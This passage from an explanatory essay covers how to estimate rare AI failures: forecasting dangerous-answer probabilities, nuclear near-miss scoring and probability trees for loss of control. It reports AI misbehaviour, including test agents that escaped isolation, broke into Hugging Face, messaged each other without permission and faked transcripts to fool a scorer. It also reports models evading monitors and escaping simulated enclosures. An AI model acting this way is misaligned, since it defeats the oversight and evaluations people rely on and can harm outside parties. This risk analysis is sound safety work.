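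They converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper limit. They assumed the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, fitted a straight line to the ten highest, and extended that line to larger numbers of queries.

In a made-up example, the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for 100,000. The developer should therefore expect one of 100,000 queries to work about once in 60 tries, even though no query in the test worked more than once in 10,000. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the probability measured for 1,000 queries had been 10⁻⁴·⁵,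 about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.3%, less than a fifth as large.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They mostly measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers. They also tested 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might give a sales or medical assistant, to see whether any would make a model pick multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The table gives their average errors as factors and compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

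| What they forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | 19 times | 330 times |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

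The results in the first row are better than they look, since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some of the others must have missed by factors in the hundreds or more. The method underestimated the most dangerous query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so its errors were more often on the cautious side.

The third row matters because many small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%, even though no single query is worth an attacker's time.

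These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, or six tenfold steps, and they tested at most three. In one of their applications, the forecasts were somewhat too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

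In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 real answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any query would produce that information more than half the time. But each full set of queries required at least a million answers, which is a lot for a method meant to reduce testing.

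### Even smaller probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of research with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They noted that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always give a count of zero. They studied the simplest case, the probability that a model's next word (or piece of a word) is a particular one.

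*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating the probability that a language model outputs a particular word, where that probability was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the word often found none and so estimated the probability as zero. Another method recombined parts of the model's internal states as though the parts were independent, and it tended to overestimate the probability.

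Parulekar and Liu instead broke the rare event into steps. Their program starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the word, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the states each round and the word appears after eight rounds, the word's probability is about 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. This was usually more accurate than the older method, but someone much more worried about underestimates than false alarms might still prefer the older method because it errs high. All of these results come from models with one, two or four layers, which are far smaller than commercial models.

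### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Some evidence about rare failures comes from incidents that nearly became disasters. In 1978 a committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse reactor incidents with the methods it used for hypothetical accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident the next year, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an analyst changes a computer model of the plant to match what went wrong, then calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the reactor core suffer damage. The analyst still assigns a chance of failure to safeguards that worked during the incident, because they might have failed another time. The result is called the *conditional core damage probability*. An incident generally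 counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

Suppose a storm cuts an imaginary plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator starts and nobody is hurt. The analyst gives that generator a 5% chance of failing, a steam-driven pump a 10% chance of failing if the generator does, and the operators a 20% chance of restoring power too late if both fail. The conditional probability is

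0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001

so this is a significant precursor. Had both generators been available, and likely to fail independently, the figure would have been 0.00005, a twentieth as large. On the other hand, if the first generator had stopped because of bad fuel, the second might have had the same fuel. Raising its chance of failing to 50% would raise the result to 0.01.

Something similar happened at the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm, and a breaker then failed to connect an emergency generator for almost two and a half hours. The NRC calculated a conditional probability of 0.002.

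When equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a broken pump raised the annual rate from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and stayed broken for three months, the increase would be 0.00008 × 0.25, or 0.00002.

In 2024 American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports, of which the NRC analysed 24 in detail. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for the year and 74 for the decade. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of near misses would have been a poor measure of risk.

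An analyst can also estimate an accident rate by adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the years of operation. If they came to 0.002 over 1,000 reactor-years, the estimate would be two core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. If no accidents occurred in that period, the 3/T bound would be 1,500 times higher. The lower figure is possible because of the plant model, and *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that most other industries have nothing as detailed.

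### Scoring the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for ways to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that there is no evidence they tampered with public models.

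Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, as Platformer reports. Her figure describes how far the incident had progressed, and a takeover could still have been very unlikely. A precursor analysis would give the probability, but it needs a definite end point, equivalent to core damage in a reactor. One possible end point is tampering with the public models, because a great many firms could then have installed the altered versions.

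The analyst would next need to know which safeguards were working. METR, a research group that tests AI models and employs two of the investigators, wants every incident investigation to establish this, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supplies much of this information. The company had not switched on the monitors that read its models' written reasoning, so they would count as unavailable in a precursor analysis, like the generator under repair. A team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, days after the break-in.

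Then the analyst would need a failure probability for each remaining barrier between the agents and the public models. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the agents could have reached those files, a 5% chance that they would have seen a reason to alter them, and a 20% chance that users would have downloaded the altered files before anyone noticed. The product is 0.3%. Engineers could check the first and third figures by staging attacks. Nobody has a failure rate for the second barrier, the agents' lack of interest in altering the files, and these agents did pick up goals from each other. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 0.01% to 8%.

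Another analyst might draw a different tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers. The barriers are also harder to treat separately than those of a reactor. Reactor parts don't look for ways around safeguards, as these agents did when they combined several unknown security flaws, and agents able to beat one barrier are more likely to beat the next.

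OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. That reduction applies to how often such incidents start. The 0.3% is the chance that an incident gets worse after it starts, so dividing it by 100 would be a mistake.

The records are less reliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts to try to fool the test's automatic scorer.

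One scored incident would not be enough to calculate a rate. The NRC can calculate one because plants have to report their faults. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar duty for AI companies and notes that other security-critical sectors already count near misses as incidents. There would be incidents to report. According to The Decoder, a METR report published two months before the breach documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own tests had taken action against real people, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector.

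### When the model suspects a test

A forecast based on tests assumes the model will behave the same way in real use. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Tests can give a biased sample of a model's behaviour, like a poll of people who know what the pollster wants to hear. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspected a test in 960 of 1,000 clean runs, only the other 40 would be informative, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour would rise from 0.3% to 7.5%. At the same rate of suspicion, it would take 25,000 clean runs to bring the bound back down to 0.3%.

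The 96% doesn't establish that the model behaved differently when it was suspicious, but AISI did find that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. An analyst could throw out the suspicious runs, but the rest would be a biased sample, probably of the scenarios that looked least like tests. A model may also be suspicious without writing it down. Without visible working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes at most for earlier models, according to the same report.

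Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were in a test, and many kept hacking to trick its scorer. A rate of misbehaviour measured in that test could overstate the rate in ordinary use. So an analyst who learns that a model recognises tests doesn't know whether to raise or lower the estimate.

Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to a model already in use, which would avoid artificial queries. The developer would still need a monitor that catches the behaviour. AISI treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

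### Different queries and new models

Even if a model never detects that it is being tested, the queries it gets in real use may differ from those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and assumed attackers who don't adapt, but real attackers change their wording when it fails. Unusual tasks can matter as much as hostile users. In the Hugging Face incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A sample of ordinary, solvable tasks could have missed the behaviour.

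The formula for the chance of at least one dangerous answer also treats queries as independent. That is reasonable for separate conversations, but not for agents that can talk to each other. More than 90% of the 533 agents active in the message exchange during the main attack quickly joined in, so they were closer to one trial than to 533 independent ones.

Failure rates have to be estimated again for each new model. AISI tested models in weak simulated enclosures with a monitor that saw only their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for every earlier model. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI tested it with its safeguards off. An analyst who had assumed a 15% failure rate for that barrier would have underestimated the rate for Mythos 5.2 by a factor of three. Developers can repeat tests on a new model within days,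 but they can't repeat near misses. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the July breach, so that model's record ends there, while the NRC can still learn from reactors that have run for decades.

### From an answer to a harm

Most of the answers that Jones and colleagues forecast were single sentences, and a sentence about a poison does no harm unless someone acts on it. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts 1,000 dangerous answers a day, or 365,000 a year. If one in 1,000 goes to a person who means harm, and one in 10,000 of those gives that person the help needed to succeed, there would be about 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 27 years. The developer can measure the number of dangerous answers by running the model. The two fractions depend on criminals and on what they could have learned elsewhere, so experts have to estimate them, as they did for SaferAI. If either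 fraction is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated attack rate is too, however many queries the developer ran.

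## Probability trees for loss of human control

Nobody can count how often an AI system's misbehaviour ends with people permanently losing control, so analysts who want to estimate the probability usually build a tree of the steps that could lead to it. Nuclear engineers did much the same for meltdowns in the 1970s, before any American commercial reactor had melted down. Reactors have since run long enough to give some idea of how well the method worked.

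### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. American reactors of the kind it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the 3/T rule, that record could show only that meltdowns happened less than once in 67 reactor-years. The study estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 300 times lower.

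The team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used event trees to trace how accidents such as a burst cooling pipe could unfold, and fault trees to divide each safety system into its parts. Pumps, valves and pipes break often enough in power stations and other industries for engineers to know their failure rates. The team added estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. It could then calculate how often a whole emergency cooling system would fail, even if no such system ever had.

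The study gave its meltdown estimate an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, from one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 4,000. After a member of Congress complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts to review it. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound. The experts could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the factor of five was too small.

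The most striking example from Lewis and colleagues was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. If rods failed independently, the chance of losing all three was 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred caused the other two rods to fail, the chance was 10⁻⁶. The study used the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their product), which is 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The ordinary average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high.

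They also objected that the team had analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. They worried about expert judgement of things nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. They had no objection to expert judgement in general. Betting odds at a racetrack are also judgements, and over time they match race results remarkably well.

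### How the estimate compares with experience

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Bartel (2016) notes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the study had correctly identified small leaks of coolant as a more important danger than large ones, and the accident was a small leak. But the study's trees had no branch in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed.

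*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident or three. That is one accident per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, or 4 to 10 times the WASH-1400 estimate of one per 20,000. If that estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents over that many reactor-years would be about 4% at most. The lower end of the observed rate is still just inside WASH-1400's range.

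The comparison is not quite fair, because the world's reactors include designs that WASH-1400 did not examine, such as the one at Chernobyl. Fukushima is a better test of the reasoning. WASH-1400 treated tsunamis as a negligible risk because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected, but the wave that hit Fukushima in 2011 was larger than the plant's designers had expected.

Specialists still disagree about the study's accuracy. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that calculations of this type dramatically underestimate accidents. Looking back after 40 years, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, called the study's frequencies "more or less right". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was 12 times too high, whereas the worldwide record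 suggests it was too low. It agreed, however, that the study's error range was much too narrow.

An error of 4 to 10 times is respectable for a calculation that had no meltdowns in its data. By comparison, the 3/T bound of one in 67 was too high by a factor of at least 30.

### What reactors had that AI lacks

WASH-1400 did this well because it had failure rates for the parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts can't divide a modern AI system into components with known failure rates, the way they can with a power grid. Its developers retrain it and release new versions, and it may fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. The paper says that for a traditional risk assessor, this is like modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

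Loss of control also has no baseline like the one SaferAI had for ransomware. It could not have happened before advanced AI systems existed, so the analyst has no earlier rate to adjust and has to estimate every branch of the tree by judgement.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known tree for loss of control is a single chain of steps that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened, and all the steps have to happen by 2070.

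| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% |
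| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

In *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned Carlsmith's chain of probabilities into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of his report's reviewers. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from less than 0.001% to more than 75%.

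### Why long chains are so sensitive

If each of six steps has a probability of 0.5, the overall probability is 1.6%. If each is 0.3, it is 0.07%, and if each is 0.7, it is about 12%. Raising each estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 little more than doubles it but increases the overall probability 160-fold. Similarly, lowering all six of Carlsmith's estimates by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising them by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%.

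Errors in different steps can partly cancel. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total will be wrong by a factor of 11. This is a real danger here, because someone who expects AI to be hard to control will probably give high figures for several steps at once.

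Dividing a forecast into more steps can also make the total probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls one version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone divides a step with a probability of 80% into three smaller ones, each needs a probability of about 93% to keep the total the same. People are often reluctant to go that high, and if they say 80% each time, the total drops to 51%. They may also forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have happened. For instance, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably failed to control them several times before.

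An estimate from a single chain can also be too low because the chain describes only one route to catastrophe. WASH-1400 added up the probabilities of many accident sequences, whereas Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes that don't follow these six steps.

### A wider search with coarser numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover more routes. Their framework sorts hazards into four main branches, covering what an AI system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to reach, and which parts of society it could harm. These branches divide into narrower categories, with five levels in all, down to individual hazards. The assessor takes one item at a time, such as knowledge of cybersecurity, and asks what would become possible if it rose to its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. The assessor also separately considers harm from AI that fails at its task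 and harm from AI that succeeds at something people don't want.

Assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the results into a report card. When the evidence is this thin, bands are better than a figure like 12.8%, which implies too much precision. But they work better for a whole scenario than for the individual steps leading to it. All six of Carlsmith's probabilities lie between 10% and 100%, and an analyst who knew only that could put their product anywhere from one in a million to certainty.

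The authors chose breadth over depth, and say they would rather have a mediocre answer to the right question than an excellent answer to the wrong one. A broad search can find hazards that a narrow test would miss, but it can't provide the missing failure rates.

### A precise figure from borrowed numbers

A preprint from June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a bow-tie diagram like the one Touzet and colleagues drew, with six threats, six consequences, and two or three barriers between each threat and the loss of control.

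One of the threats is an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The preprint gives this a probability of 20%. It then assumes that training the AI to accept correction fails 60% of the time, monitoring fails 50% of the time and other alignment techniques fail 45% of the time. The result is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

Adding the most likely values for all six threats gives 12.4%. A simulation that varies each input within a range produces the published 12.8%.

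These inputs are not failure rates of the kind a pump has. The supposed 60% failure rate for keeping an AI in a sealed environment comes partly from informal games in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. The 45% for alignment techniques draws on Carlsmith's 40% for the third step, which concerns how hard it is to build safe systems rather than how often a barrier fails. Many other inputs were inferred, with "no direct quote" found, according to the appendix.

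The preprint also takes some of its inputs from published estimates of the probability of the final catastrophe, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI. It then presents its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, but a result partly derived from those estimates was unlikely to differ much from them.

The range is narrow mostly because the simulation draws every input independently, so high draws tend to cancel low ones. Setting all the threats and barriers to their lowest values gives about 4%, and setting them all to their highest gives 30%. The assumption that barriers fail independently matters even more. If barriers failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the most likely values would give a total of 38% instead of 12.4%. Barrier failures are probably somewhat dependent, as they were in the Hugging Face breach.

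The preprint also presents its severity score as the expected severity if control is lost, although its formula has already multiplied severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. The score is 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, from which the preprint concludes that the remaining barriers would usually limit the harm. Without the 12.8% factor, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could happen together.

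### Which average a decision needs

Analysts can also get very different totals from the same estimates by averaging them differently. Alex Bates's *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) surveyed people interested in AI risk about steps like Carlsmith's. A computer picked an answer for each step, multiplied them and repeated this many times. One very low answer is enough to make a whole product small, so many of the products were far below a typical estimate. Bates summarised them with a geometric mean and got 1.6%. (Six steps of 0.5 give the same figure by coincidence.)

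The usual objection is that decisions should be based on the arithmetic mean. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that all six steps have a probability of 0.3 or that all six have a probability of 0.7. Catastrophe would occur in about 1 of 1,000 worlds in the first case and about 118 of 1,000 in the second. Since the analyst doesn't know which case is true, the chance of catastrophe is the average of the two, about 5.9%. Their geometric mean is only 0.9%. A safeguard that was certain to prevent the catastrophe and cost 3% as much would be worth buying at 5.9% but not at 0.9%.

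Forecasters sometimes combine different people's odds by taking their geometric mean, and this can work well on ordinary questions. The result may be a good guess at what a sensible forecaster would say. But when an analyst is unsure which of several probabilities is right, as with the control rods in WASH-1400, the geometric mean doesn't give the chance of the event.

Bates's simulation also mixed different people's answers within one chain, which SaferAI's cyber model avoids. In the example, drawing 0.3 or 0.7 independently for each step would lower even the arithmetic mean from 5.9% to 1.6%.

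Bates was right that an average can hide the shape of the uncertainty. In the example, nearly all the danger comes from one of the two possibilities, so research showing which is true would be very valuable.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any such totals. They start from the principle that a state that limits people's freedom because of a risk owes them an explanation of how it knows about the risk. They then argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, all of which fail for human extinction by AI.

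A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases. A motor insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

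A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it.

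The probabilities must therefore rest on judgement, which readers might trust if the forecaster had a good record. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the written reasons for such figures were mostly speculation, without any quantitative model. They also doubt that a good record on other questions makes a forecaster reliable on this one.

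They add that ordinary scores can't detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another also knows the true probabilities but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of telling them apart with one common score, and a trillion with another.

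This last argument is weaker than it seems, because those scores mix rare events with common ones. An analyst could look only at events that the second forecaster gave a 1% chance. Among 3,000 of them, about 15 would happen instead of the expected 30, which would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration. Collecting that many would take about 300,000 forecasts, which is still a lot but far fewer than a hundred million. The doubt about whether skill carries over is harder to answer. The tournament's results so far don't remove that doubt, since accuracy had almost no relation to views on catastrophe.

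### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk and want governments to reject them. One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a political position that better estimates wouldn't settle.

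Another reply is to use several reference classes when no single one fits. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this for AI takeover in a 2023 essay, treating the results as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that three classes give risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Equal weights give about 2%. An analyst who gives the first class 80% of the weight and the others 10% each gets 0.7%. The estimate changes by a factor of three, which is small compared with the gaps between experts' estimates, and readers can see which choice caused the change.

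But averaging several reference classes doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing, such as an opponent that can outthink people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has a perfect reference class and that the problem is one of degree. The dispute is therefore about whether the available classes are close enough to estimate the risk to within a factor of ten, say, and nobody has found a way to test that.

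The strongest case for probability trees is that they show where people disagree, which is useful whatever the total. Suppose two people accept all of Carlsmith's figures except the one for the fifth step, where one says 40% and the other says 4%. Their totals are 5% and 0.5%. The tree lets them trace this tenfold difference to a disagreement about whether people could stop a failure that had already done great damage. They can then look for evidence on that question, for example from shutdown drills or from incidents in which agents escaped.

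Some steps also become easier to judge with time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of concrete milestones, and Carlsmith's first two steps are close to being such milestones. A reader who now considers both settled but keeps Carlsmith's other figures would get a total of about 10% instead of 5%. Most of the remaining dispute would then be about the next three steps.

A tree is less helpful when people disagree a little about every step. If one person gives every step a probability of 0.3 and another gives every step 0.7, they have no single step to investigate. The tournament's organisers found something similar in a follow-up study, where many disagreements about AI came from broader differences in worldview.

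Reactor engineers found their tree useful even while they argued about the total probability it gave. The Reactor Safety Study had found that a problem with one type of valve was the largest contributor to the chance of a meltdown in one of the two reactors. Engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected plants by the time Lewis and colleagues reported. Where data were too poor for calculation, the reviewers still recommended drawing such trees to show how accidents could unfold, "without pressure to quantify."
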